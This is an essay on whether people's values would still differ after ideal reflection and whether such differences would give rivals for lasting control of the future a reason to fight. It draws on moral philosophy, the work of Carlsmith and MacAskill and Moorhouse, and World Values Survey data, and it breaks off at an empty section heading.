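# Winner-takes-all conflict between people whose values differ on reflection

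## The question and the argument behind it

People can agree on the facts and still disagree about what matters, and some of that disagreement may survive any amount of learning and careful thought. The damage this can do has been limited so far because nobody has ever controlled enough of the world to impose one complete vision of the good on everyone else. Philosophers and researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have asked what would happen if a future contest gave one party lasting control of most resources. According to one argument, losing such a contest to another human could be nearly as bad, by the loser's own standards, as losing to a machine with alien goals.

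Suppose Anna and Ben both want cheaper medicine and less poverty, and would vote the same way on almost any bill likely to come before a parliament. Both have also thought for a long time about what people should do with whole galaxies if they can one day use them. Anna believes that pleasure is what makes a life good. She would turn all available matter into minds that feel the most intense pleasure physics permits, and she sees no harm in the same perfect hour repeating forever. Ben wants people who lead varied lives, get bored and move on, love others who really exist, and find out how the actual world works. He thinks a mind in permanent bliss, with no contact with anything outside itself, is hardly worth creating. Neither of them is cruel or mistaken about the facts.

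The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) says in *An even deeper atheism* that a decent number of people, including some of his friends, would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or bliss without contact with reality. Other people he discusses think that either would leave the future with almost no value.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), explain why people like Anna and Ben get along well at present. Health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose, so people with different ultimate aims all want more of them. Anna and Ben can campaign for the same hospital, for example. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two moral views that each list improvements to the world in order of priority. The top entries match, but further down the lists have no entries in common, and eventually pursuing one side's best future rules out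 the other's. Anna and Ben reach that point when they have to decide what to do with a galaxy.

### Four terms

A person's *values on reflection* are what that person would value after an idealised process of learning, reasoning and removing inconsistencies, by standards the person accepts. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), an early proposal about what a very powerful AI should aim at, gives a simple case. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense, Fred wants box B. In a harder case, Fred plans to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of what Fred wants on reflection, because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the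 plan.

The clause about standards the person accepts matters because a drug that made Ben indifferent to reality would change his values without showing what he values on reflection. However, the people who enter a contest have not gone through this idealised reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people today would dismiss the idea of such reflection, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or find their idealised self alien and unwelcome. The argument can still hold, provided the winner pursues settled values that the loser does not share. But the loser may then face a rival's unreflective values, which could be worse or better than the reflective ones.

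A party's *stake* in a contest is the value of its own victory minus the value of its rival's victory, both judged by that party's values. Suppose Anna gives 100 to the future she would build and 0 to a universe full of paperclips, the stock example of what a machine with the wrong goal might make. She gives 5 to Ben's future, which contains some pleasure, but far less than the same matter could have produced. Her stake is then 100 against the machine and 95 against Ben. These numbers are invented, but they help make the question specific enough to argue about. For how many pairs of people is one person's stake against the other close to that person's stake against the machine? Ben's stake against Anna is calculated separately and may be smaller than hers against him.

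In a *winner-takes-all contest*, the winner gets control of nearly everything at issue and the losers get nearly nothing. *Lock-in* is an outcome that cannot be undone, or that persists for an extremely long time. Either can occur without the other. A presidential election gives one candidate the whole office, but the loser can run again a few years later. A permanent partition of a territory between two states would be locked in, but neither state would control the whole territory. The contest that people worry about here is both winner-takes-all and locked in.

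### The five premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Reflective values diverge. Many people would still value different things after the best reflection they could do.
2. Divergent values, intensely optimised, want futures nearly worthless to each other. To optimise intensely is to search a very large space of possible futures for the one that scores highest on a given set of values.
3. A share of the resources does not satisfy those values.
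4. The contest gives the winner nearly everything, for good.
5. The rivals would make no settlement, or would not keep the one they made.

The claim that people diverge on reflection is independent of the claim that divergence is disastrous. Reflection might bring almost everyone to a single view, even if any remaining difference would be ruinous. Or people might end up with somewhat different values but still be delighted with each other's best futures. The claim that even slight differences in values are disastrous is called value fragility.

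MacAskill and Moorhouse compare divergence in values to two people walking from the same spot. After ten metres they are still close together, whichever way each went, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction has put them far apart. On this analogy, humanity has walked about ten metres. The analogy assumes that nothing draws the walkers to one place, which is the point in dispute. If the arguments for one moral view are much stronger than those for the rest, people could end up in the same place however far they walked. Carlsmith calls robust convergence among humans a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". That is fair, but the opposite hypothesis is also empirical, and a few examples of lasting disagreement among philosophers do not settle how far billions of people would differ.

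Whether the premise about shares holds depends on the kind of values a person has. Anna's values are *linear*, meaning that twice the resources is always twice as good. Someone who mainly wants a long and happy life among friends has *saturating* values, which a small amount of resources satisfies almost completely. A thousandth of the accessible universe would be almost a total loss for Anna, but more than enough for the other person.

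Carlsmith observes that people have never had identical values, and that they have lived together partly because laws, rivals and limited power kept any of them from becoming an all-powerful dictator. He thinks much of the danger in a winner-takes-all conflict comes from imagining any single agent, human or machine, in that position. Without a dictator, large differences in values are an ordinary part of political life, though he adds that a world with many powerful agents could still go badly for those who have no power.

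### High stakes and a reason to fight

These premises can lead to two conclusions that are easy to confuse. One is that the *stakes are high*, meaning that the gap between winning and losing is large. The other is that there is a *reason to fight*, meaning that gambling on victory is better than the best available settlement. Suppose Anna can either fight Ben for everything or accept a deal, and compare a deal worth 50 to her with one worth 99.

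| | Deal worth 50 | Deal worth 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna wins the fight | 100 | 100 |
| Anna loses the fight | 0 | 0 |
| Anna's stake | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of winning she needs, if fighting costs her nothing | above 50% | above 99% |
| Chance of winning she needs, if fighting costs her 10 | above 60% | no chance is high enough |

Anna's stake is the same in both columns. If the better deal is available, she should refuse to fight even if she has a 98 per cent chance of winning and would lose nothing from the fighting itself. A deal could be worth 50 to her because she has linear values and gets half the resources, or 99 because the two sides want different things. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, people with common-sense values take the Milky Way, a group that wants the greatest possible total wellbeing takes all the other galaxies, and each side gets very nearly the best future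 it could have.

The general rule is short. Write W for the value of winning, L for the value of losing, S for the settlement, c for the cost of fighting and p for the chance of victory. Fighting beats settling when pW + (1 − p)L − c is greater than S, which is the same as

p > (S + c − L) / (W − L).

The denominator of that fraction is the stake. If W, L and S all grow a hundredfold while the cost of fighting stays at 10, the chance Anna needs falls from 60 per cent to 50.1 per cent in the first column and comes to 99.1 per cent in the second. A very high stake therefore makes the cost of fighting negligible. This is serious because that cost is one of the things that keep rivals at peace. But a higher stake doesn't change how victory compares with a good settlement.

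The stakes are high if people's values differ (premise 1), each would find the other's optimised future nearly worthless (premise 2), and the winner gets to build their own (premise 4). The value of a share is irrelevant to the stakes, which are the difference in value between one side's outright victory and the other's. Anna has a reason to fight only if a settlement would also be poor, either because it gives her too little (premise 3) or because Ben may not honour it (premise 5).

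The argument for conflict, as opposed to the argument for high stakes, depends most on premise 5, the risk that a deal will be broken. Suppose two sides both have linear values and can split everything in half, certain that the split will hold. Each would need better than even odds to prefer a fight, and they cannot both have them. If one side is stronger, they can shift the split in its favour until neither would gain by fighting. So the fact that a share is not enough gives both sides a reason to fight only if at least one of them overrates its chances. Now suppose Anna has a deal worth 99, but there is only an even chance that Ben will keep it, and a breach would leave her with nothing. The deal is then worth 49.5 to her, slightly less than a costless fight at even odds. Anna would have been satisfied with a modest share, but the risk of a breach gives her a reason to fight.

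"Reason" here means a reason by the party's own values, which may include a horror of killing or a respect for what belongs to others. Such attitudes raise c, or make a victory by force worth less. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), bases his case for worrying less about AI mainly on how much an attacker would lose in a violent takeover. A commenter on another copy of the essay writes that they share values fully with almost nobody on Earth, for selfish as well as moral reasons, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered them. This is good evidence that differing values do not produce war by themselves. It is weaker evidence about a contest in which using force brings only small losses and the prize is permanent, because people have almost never lived in such conditions.

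The reason to fight has a peaceful counterpart, which is that if nobody else will ever come to share your values, perhaps you should gather all the power you can. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer with some illustrative arithmetic. In a world where almost nobody converges, a person with a billionth of all power might expect a future with a hundred-millionth of the value that total control would bring. Multiplying this power by a hundred over a lifetime would raise the figure to a millionth. If people do broadly converge, the future is already worth far more to that person, and a lifetime spent making it safer or better could plausibly add more than a millionth. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that someone unsure whether people converge should act mostly as if they do, unless that person can multiply their own power enormously. This exception is awkward because the serious contenders in a winner-takes-all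 contest are the people most likely to fall under it.

### Where the question came from

Yudkowsky wanted the first very powerful AI to act on what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, as far as those wishes agree. One of his stated aims was to avoid giving people alive today a motive to fight over its initial rules. He set aside projects whose leaders merely want to rule the world, and projects too reckless to suspect their own mistakes, and asked whether the rest would have anything to fight over. He answered "I honestly don't know", and thought that careful people who did not know could agree not to care. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005) objected that this discounted the politics that would come before such a machine. An agreement based on ignorance could also fail if somebody found out that they did have something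 to fight over.

Criticism from the economist Robin Hanson brought the question back. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he argued that our human descendants would come to hold values very different from ours even if nobody built AI, perhaps soon enough to come into conflict with people now living. He added in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that we should think of future AIs as descendants rather than invading aliens. Carlsmith took up the criticism in January 2024 in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, then asked in *An even deeper atheism* whether the usual reasons for distrusting a machine's values are also reasons to distrust other people's, so that most humans are "paperclippers relative to each other". He knew that many who fear AI see this as a quarrel over a prize that would harm whoever won it, and he granted that raising the question could divide people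 and speed up a race. He did not answer yes, and he expects that a great many humans, given the power a machine might gain, would do much better than paperclips.

In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse published the fullest treatment of reflection and compromise, and working through it made MacAskill more hopeful. He now puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be, up from less than 1 per cent.

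## Whether ideal reflection would bring people to the same values

Anna and Ben have each thought for a long time about what people should do with a galaxy, and they still disagree, but neither has thought under ideal conditions. Anna may have overlooked something about bliss, and Ben may have mistaken a habit for a principle. If they were wiser, they might want the same future. This would be *convergence*, where different people's values on reflection end up the same, or close enough that each would be content with the other's best future. Premise 1 is that this would not happen for many people.

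Philosophers have debated claims closely related to this premise for decades, mostly without considering conflict. They were asking what makes something good or right, and one group of answers appeals to what a suitably improved person would want or approve of.

### What idealising theories need

Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if every *ideal observer* would approve of it. Such an observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture them all vividly, has no personal interest in the matter, and is consistent, but is otherwise a normal human being. If one ideal observer would approve of Anna's galaxy and another would condemn it, building it is neither right nor wrong. Firth's theory therefore needs ideal observers to agree, at least on the questions that people expect morality to answer.

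Peter Railton's theory, from the 1980s, is about what is good for a particular person. He describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would be hard on his stomach. A version of Lonnie who knew everything about his body and his situation would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are what is good for him. The theory doesn't require the fully informed versions of different people to agree. Anna's could always recommend something different from Ben's, and each would still be right about what is good for Anna or for Ben.

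David Lewis argued in 1989 that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it once we had the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. He took valuing something to mean wanting to want it, so a smoker who wishes the craving would go away wants cigarettes without valuing them. Whether his theory requires convergence depends on who "we" are. If all human beings would respond alike, there are values for all human beings; otherwise, there are only values for particular groups.

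Like Railton's account, the argument about conflict requires only that each contestant has something that counts as their values on reflection, and that those values differ. It can leave open whether there is a right answer for everyone. But most arguments about convergence come from philosophers who did want such an answer, and who therefore defend or attack much stronger claims than the argument about conflict needs.

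### Smith's bet on rational agreement

Michael Smith made the boldest claim for convergence in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He wanted to make morality objective without positing any mysterious moral properties. He began by distinguishing reasons that merely explain why somebody acted from reasons that justify the act. *Converging on values* (Hubin, 1999) summarises his view as holding that justifying reasons depend on what a fully rational agent would want the actual agent to do.

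Smith's fully rational agents have no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones. They imagine their options vividly, they are not depressed or apathetic, and their desires are general and coherent. None of these conditions requires any particular aim, such as kindness or pleasure. Smith saw that people could therefore meet them all and still want different things, which would make morality different for different people. So he added the condition that the desires that justify action are those on which all fully rational agents would converge.

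He meant "all" to include every possible agent. Smith (2024) explains why in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*. If everyone alive happened to want only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible, their agreement would be an accident. Everybody in another possible world might have wanted something else, and morality there would have been different.

Accidental agreement would be enough to prevent a war, however. If every human being who could ever compete for power happened to want Anna's galaxy, they would have no quarrel about what to build, whatever imaginary creatures might want. So someone who hopes that premise 1 is false loses little by giving up Smith's thesis. Refuting Smith also does not show that Anna and Ben would go on disagreeing.

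Convergence in Smith's sense also differs from the kind that would prevent conflict. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) illustrates this with an example. If Anna and Ben both want Ben to have the larger slice of cake, they agree about how the world should go, but they have not converged in Smith's sense, because only Ben wants the cake for himself. They would have converged if each wanted the larger slice for themselves. Perfectly rational egoists who each wanted only their own pleasure would have converged completely in this sense, yet they could fight each other to the death.

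Tastes are a further complication. Smith prefers beer to wine and does not expect full rationality to change that. He treats a taste as part of a person's circumstances, so he can agree that he would have a reason to visit the wine bar if he preferred wine. Sobel examines this reply using the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he ever comes to like it, so his dislike is a taste. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he wants to avoid being cruel even if he someday comes to desire it. Sobel concludes that full convergence requires rational agents to agree about which preferences are mere tastes and also to agree in their ideals. At present people disagree even about the status of fashion, since some want to be well dressed only while they care about it and others want to be well dressed even if they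 stop caring.

Suppose Ben grants that someone should give him endless bliss if he ever comes to prefer it. Then, on Gibbard's distinction, his attachment to reality is a taste, and he and Anna agree about more than they thought. If he instead wants to stay in touch with reality whatever he may come to prefer, but sees no failing in people who choose otherwise, he has what Gibbard calls an existential ideal. That gives him no objection to how Anna lives. He has a deep quarrel with her only if he holds the ideal for everyone, including the minds she proposes to create. Some ideals of that sort would probably survive reflection, but a list of everything thoughtful people differ on would greatly overstate how much they have to fight about.

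### The record of past agreement

Smith drew his evidence for convergence from history. He said moral argument tends to bring people to agree, and he thought the best explanation was that they were all converging on the same unobvious truths. He added that argument has resolved entrenched disputes before, and that people who share words like "cruel" and "courageous", which both describe and judge, already agree about a good deal.

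Sobel objects that much of the moral argument that produced the agreement was poor. The speakers were persuasive for reasons other than the strength of their case, and the audience was often in no position to object, or had grown up with the same moral education. Forethought's essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse gives an example that fits this objection. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the United States government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 the Church's president received a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their disapproval is presumably sincere, but it is no evidence of what anyone would conclude after careful reasoning.

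Sobel would be impressed by a series of cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of the facts and the logic, but Smith does not supply them. A shared moral vocabulary is not a substitute, because people who all use "cruel" to condemn agreed before the argument started. Derek Parfit had written in 1984 that ethics without religion was so young that nobody could yet predict whether it would reach agreement, as mathematics has. Smith endorsed the remark, and Sobel used it against him. If religious authority produced most of the moral agreement in history, Sobel argued, that agreement is weak evidence of what people would conclude without it. By the same reasoning, though, disagreement among people who have hardly begun to reflect is weak evidence that they would still disagree when they had finished.

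Thirty years later, Smith says that his attempt to show that ideal reasoners would converge failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Each studies the other's premises, finds grounds to reject them, and makes his own beliefs and desires coherent. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon doesn't. If ideal reasoners converge, at least one of the two has reasoned from a bad premise, and Smith needs a way to tell which. He cannot define good premises as those that lead to the truth about what is desirable, because he was using convergence to establish that there is any such truth. In the book he had tried to disqualify reasoners guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he could not identify either fault without first assuming which conclusions were correct.

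Smith still defends objective morality. He now argues that agents can be better or worse as agents, just as a parasite can be better or worse as a parasite depending on how well it lives off its host, and that this standard gives every reflective agent duties. Even if he is right, Anna and Ben could perform all their duties to each other and still want to fill an empty galaxy with different things.

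### Parfit's two convergences

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit made two claims that sound alike. The first is that the best versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism and rule consequentialism, three traditions that most philosophers regard as rivals, agree on a set of moral principles. Baumann's *In Search of the Trinity* (2021) argues that whether this leaves three theories with the same verdicts or a single combined theory, it does not give Parfit the support for moral truth that he wanted. For Anna and Ben, the scope of the agreement matters more. Principles about which acts are wrong may forbid either of them to seize the other's galaxy, but they need not determine which galaxy is better.

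Parfit also thought that if everyone knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and was free of distorting influences, nearly all of them would have similar beliefs about what matters. He thought his wider view depended on this claim. He believed that people can recognise truths about reasons in something like the way they recognise mathematical truths, which would be hard to maintain if people under ideal conditions contradicted each other on the deepest questions.

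Parfit defended the claim by explaining disagreements away. He argued that self-interest distorts some people's judgment, religion shapes others', and some apparent disputes are about different questions. Explanations like these are often right. But if "distorting influence" is defined to include whatever makes a person disagree, the claim can't be proved wrong and no longer predicts anything. Sobel makes the same point at the start of his paper, noting that a philosopher can always guarantee convergence by saying that people have deliberated properly only if they reach the approved conclusion.

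### Caligula

Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, a character who poses a problem for both sides. This Caligula wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible. He makes no mistakes of fact or logic, his plans serve his aim, and he would endorse that aim however long he thought about it.

To maintain that all rational agents would agree, Smith has to find Caligula's mistake. Caligula knows exactly what agony is like for his victims and enjoys knowing it, so he isn't ignorant. His aim is as general as a utilitarian's, and a single aim cannot conflict with itself. Smith in effect concedes the point in his 2024 paper, where he allows that desires can be informed, general and coherent and still be idiosyncratic. Parfit has a better answer, because he can say that the nature of agony gives everyone a reason to prevent it and that Caligula is blind to this reason. But Parfit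 then has to explain why this blindness is a defect in Caligula's thinking that ideal conditions would remove. Otherwise, Caligula is a counterexample to the claim that ideal conditions lead to agreement.

Those who deny convergence also face the awkward question of whether Caligula has good reason to torture people. Sharon Street, in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), accepts that he does. For her, what a person has reason to do depends on that person's own values, once those values are consistent. She thinks the conclusion sounds monstrous mainly because readers picture a human sadist, who would have many other attachments that his cruelty would conflict with. A creature with no aim but Caligula's would be stranger than any human being, and the rest of us would have every reason to stop it. Gibbard does not have to accept that Caligula has good reason to torture, because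 on his view calling an act reasonable expresses the speaker's own acceptance of norms that permit it. He can therefore say flatly that Caligula ought not to torture anyone, while granting that no argument would persuade Caligula.

The title of Street's paper refers to a man imagined by Parfit who cares about his future pains as most people do, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. A reply to Street, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), shows how much a one-line description of such a person can leave out. Suppose his indifference vanishes at midnight, when Tuesday arrives and he bitterly regrets the operation he scheduled. Then his earlier self has been acting against his later one, and it is doubtful that he is one coherent person. Caligula calls for the same care, because it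 is easier to call him coherent than to describe a whole life organised around his aim.

Even a fully described Caligula would show only that a coherent person with that aim is possible. That would refute Smith's original thesis, which concerned every possible agent, but it gives very little support to premise 1, which concerns people who might actually compete for the future. Real torturers tend to have grievances, hold false beliefs about their victims, and care about other things, so reflection could change their aims. Anna and Ben are better evidence for the premise than Caligula because people like them exist.

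### If there is a moral truth, and if there isn't

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that widespread agreement is unlikely even among people with good information, advanced technology and time to think, whether or not there is an objective moral truth.

If moral realism is correct, some moral view is true whatever anyone thinks of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider agreement more likely in this case, since there would be a true view for people to find. But that view might be nothing like what people now want, and many would find it weird or even repellent. They ask whether you would give a stranger the money for your partner's birthday present if you suspected that, after countless years of reflection, you could no longer justify caring more about your partner than about the stranger.

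Agreement about moral truth might not lead people to pursue the same things, whether or not moral belief necessarily motivates. According to *internalists*, nobody can sincerely believe that stealing is wrong without being at least somewhat averse to it. If so, people who like their present lives have a motive to avoid learning what morality demands, as some people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. According to *externalists*, a person can hold the belief and remain unmoved, like the many people who think they ought to give more but don't.

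The internalist half of this argument supports premise 1 less than the externalist half does. If realism and internalism are both correct, people who finished reflecting would share at least some of their aims. Someone who refuses to learn an unwelcome truth has not finished reflecting, so the refusal shows only that they will enter the contest with unreflective values. (Some people may sincerely accept standards of reflection that rule out certain questions, and for them the refusal is part of the ideal process.) If externalism is correct, two people could complete their reflection, agree about every moral truth, and still want different things.

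Now suppose that there is no moral truth independent of what people care about. On the simplest version of this view, one outcome is better than another for you if you prefer it. People's preferences differ, if only because each person cares especially about their own survival. On a more careful version, the better outcome is the one that an idealised you would prefer, so agreement depends on whether different people's idealised selves would prefer the same outcomes. They would if there were a single correct way to idealise. But people give up on objective moral truth because they distrust the idea of an objectively correct answer in such matters, so it would be odd for them to accept one about how to reflect.

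People reflect in different ways from different starting points, and their conclusions depend on a large number of *free parameters*, questions that the facts and the demands of consistency leave open. Examples include how much weight one kind of good should have against another, and whether the tenth great symphony adds as much as the first. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with two people, call them Anna and Clara, who agree about nearly everything. Both are classical utilitarians, so they think the best future is the one with the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. They still have to decide what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experience is the best one to produce. Anna might choose a wordless rapture, and Clara something like the feeling of suddenly understanding a hard problem. Most of the candidates are experiences that no human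 being has ever had. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare Anna and Clara choosing the same one merely because both are human to two people picking the same needle from an astronomical haystack.

Pleasures have no obvious feeling in common that Anna and Clara could measure to settle the matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this point with examples from Parfit, whose list runs from a drink when one is very thirsty to music, tragic literature, the solution of a hard problem, and the knowledge that one's child is happy. How strongly an experience attracts the person having it is also a doubtful measure of how good it is. People already value hard exercise and sad films, which are not attractive in any simple way, and they distrust some of the experiences that attract them most.

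People also have to choose how to reflect. When two of Anna's convictions conflict, she has to decide which to give up, or whether to mind the conflict at all. She has to weigh her intuitions about cases against the simplicity of a principle, and decide how far she is willing to move from her present views. Clever advisers would not remove these choices. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to pick AI advisers who already share their outlook, much as politicians now pick human ones.

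Small chances of disagreement add up over many questions. Suppose that two people face twenty open questions and have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others. The chance that they agree on all twenty is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12 per cent. These figures are invented, and the result depends on the assumption of independence.

Their picture of reflection as a partly random walk rests on the same assumption. If two views start at one point and wander at random and independently, the expected distance between them grows with the square root of time, so four times as much reflection doubles the gap. That gap is √2 times the expected distance of either view from the start. But people don't reflect independently, because they have similar brains, read the same arguments and talk to one another. If the correlation between two people's steps is ρ, the expected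 gap is √(2(1 − ρ)) times the expected distance of either from the start. With a correlation of 0.99, the gap is about 14 per cent of that distance, so the two would end up far from where they began but fairly near each other. The gap would still grow without limit unless something also pulled them back towards a common point, in which case it would level off.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe one way that reflection might lead people to the same values. It is hard to imagine being in intense pain without thinking that one is in pain. If the goodness of an experience were equally obvious to whoever had it, Anna and Clara could each try the candidate experiences and would come to agree about how good they are. Minds of quite different kinds might agree too. MacAskill and Moorhouse see some merit in this idea but are not very confident in it. The best experiences may also be so alien that Anna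 could not have them and still be Anna, just as a human cannot find out what it is like to be a bat without ceasing to be human.

Free parameters also matter less if people are relaxed about them. Suppose Clara realises that she favours insight over rapture only because of an accident of her upbringing. She might then decide that Anna's future is almost as good as her own. Smith would have expected this reaction, because he thought that finding out a desire is arbitrary tends to undermine its authority. Sobel thinks that it need not. He likes chocolate ice cream more than vanilla, and he has a perfectly good reason to order chocolate even though he knows he could be just as rational without the preference. Either reaction is consistent, so the philosophy does not settle how Clara would respond. Some readers of the essay told MacAskill and Moorhouse that they expected, on reflection, to want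 other people to get what those people want. The two compare this to a six-year-old's certainty that she and a classmate will be best friends forever. The comparison is a good warning against confidence, though the readers' expectation could still turn out to be right.

### One person, several endpoints

If different ways of reflecting can lead two people to different values, they can also lead one person to different values. Ben might spend ten years with the case for pleasure before he reads the case against it, or he might read them in the other order. He might reflect alone or among friends, as he is now or with a much larger mind. If he would accept each of these as a fair way to reflect, but they would leave him with different values, it is unclear which values are his values on reflection.

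In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Carlsmith sees no privileged way to idealise a person, and so no guarantee that the facts about Ben determine a single set of idealised values. Ben could consult many possible future versions of himself, each wise by standards he accepts, and find that they disagree. At some point he would have to decide which of them to become, and he would then be creating his values as much as discovering them. An enormously enhanced version of Ben might also seem like a stranger to him, and he has no obligation to do what that version wants merely because it used to be him.

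This complicates premise 1, though its supporters tend to overlook it. Ben's stake in a contest with Anna depends on his reflective values, so if he has several sets of them, he has several stakes, which may differ greatly. One set might even lead him to agree with Anna. He could then hardly regard her victory as wholly foreign to him, since he might have come to want the same future through a process he considers fair.

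Carlsmith does not think reflection is hopelessly sensitive. His best guess is that, on the most natural ways of understanding it, small variations on a single person will often end up with the same values. Small differences could still sometimes matter, just as most raindrops that land close together in hilly country run into the same valley, but near a ridge a few centimetres decide which valley a drop reaches. For a contest, it matters whether Anna and Ben would end up with the same values, and Carlsmith's guess is about people far more alike than they are. It is also only a guess, but it counts against the idea that any difference between two people, however slight, will remain after reflection.

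### Doing without convergence

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) recommend that people who work on AI stop relying on what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up agreeing. They believe that much of the field has adopted this assumption without saying so. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians found they could replace with a different axiom and still get a consistent geometry. They suspect that one can likewise drop convergence and keep the rest of AI safety and ethics.

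Leibo and colleagues then drop the assumption of convergence more thoroughly than most critics would. They drop it for questions of fact as well as value, because communities also have different norms about what counts as evidence: experiment in one place, scripture or the word of elders in another. They treat disagreement as a permanent part of social life and ask how people can live together in spite of it. The quilt in their title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing together a large and colourful quilt, rather than getting a clearer view of some deep truth.

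They name Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition as an example of the axiom. This is not quite fair, since his machine was to act on people's reflective wishes only to the extent that those wishes agree. Their practical advice is still sensible, because it is unwise to rely on a plan that works only if people converge when nobody knows whether they will.

Leibo and colleagues' argument is weaker as evidence that people would not converge. They point to disagreements that persist through more education, more information and more time to think, but these might still end under ideal reflection, which goes far beyond a university education. Their comparison with geometry is also limited, because although mathematicians can choose their axioms, surveyors have to find out what shape the ground is. Leibo and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that plane geometry doesn't work for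 describing a sphere. They also say that people should study empirically whether humanity's long conversation leads to agreement, rather than assume an answer.

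## What is known about how far human values differ

Nobody has observed people reflecting under ideal conditions, so all the evidence on premise 1 is indirect. Researchers have asked people in many countries what they value, brought political opponents together to talk for a weekend, surveyed professional philosophers, and used AI to help groups find common ground. They mostly asked about policy or everyday morality, and they asked hardly anyone how they would use resources on the scale of a galaxy.

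### Agreeing on means and agreeing on ends

People can disagree about a policy while wanting the same things. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Perhaps one thinks families would pressure elderly relatives and the other doesn't. Better evidence could end that dispute, but not one between someone who thinks life is sacred and someone who thinks people may end their own lives if they choose.

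People can also agree about a policy while wanting different things, as Anna and Ben do when they campaign for the same hospital. They agree on health as a means, but we can't infer from that what each wants health for.

Differences in values matter more as people get richer. Suppose Anna and Ben share a budget, and both think the first 8 units should go on food and medicine. Anna would spend the rest on bliss, and Ben would spend it on varied lives in contact with reality. They agree on 80 per cent of the spending if the budget is 10 units, but on only 0.8 per cent if it is 1,000. In both cases, they would give a pollster the same answers about food and medicine. A poll taken while the budget is small is therefore very weak evidence of how they would spend a large one.

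The example assumes that both of them value the shared goods only as means. Many people also value freedom for its own sake, and some of their agreement would remain even if resources were abundant. Surveys that ask whether freedom is important rarely distinguish between these two reasons for valuing it. Public answers may also be more alike than private convictions because, as the Forethought essay points out, anyone who voices very unusual moral views risks disapproval and may find it harder to trade and cooperate.

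### Forty years of survey answers

The World Values Survey has collected answers to many of the same questions around the world since 1981. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to 40 questions that appeared in every round. They put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, took each country's average, and calculated how widely the averages were spread. Between 1981 and 2022 the spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions.

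Differences between countries grew most on questions about personal freedom. The standard deviation of the national averages rose by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, and by 61 per cent for whether euthanasia is. The share of people who listed obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

Many social scientists had expected values to converge. Ronald Inglehart argued that economic development leads people to care less about obedience and more about autonomy and self-expression, which Christian Welzel called *emancipative* values. According to *Cultures and Persons*, Welzel found that these values had risen in almost all the nations he sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. He also found, across 49 nations, that wealth and emancipative values reinforce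 each other, although he extrapolated some missing early scores from later ones. *Emancipating Sexuality* reports that the rise continued in the 2011 to 2014 survey round.

National averages can move apart even when almost all of them are rising. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020. Over about the same period, the average rating for whether homosexuality is justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. If Hong Kong is following Canada more slowly, the gap will eventually close. That explanation does not fit Pakistan's answers about obedience, and Jackson and Medvedev found that Asian and African averages stayed about the same on the seven questions where the global spread grew most. They also found that divergence has slowed and that neighbouring countries have become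 more alike.

None of this comes close to a test of ideal reflection, because people answered on the spot. The trends over time do not measure reflection either, because liberal values could have spread without people thinking any harder. The Forethought essay suggests that the first countries to industrialise may have happened to be fairly liberal and others copied them, that liberal societies may do better in a post-industrial economy, or that countries may conform in order to trade and avoid war.

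National averages also show little about how far two people like Anna and Ben differ, who could live in the same street. Jackson and Medvedev found that disagreement within countries grew in some and shrank in others, with no general trend. Countries whose citizens disagree a lot among themselves, such as India and South Africa, tend to have averages close to those of the rest of the world, which can happen because their citizens' disagreements cancel out.

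### A weekend in Dallas

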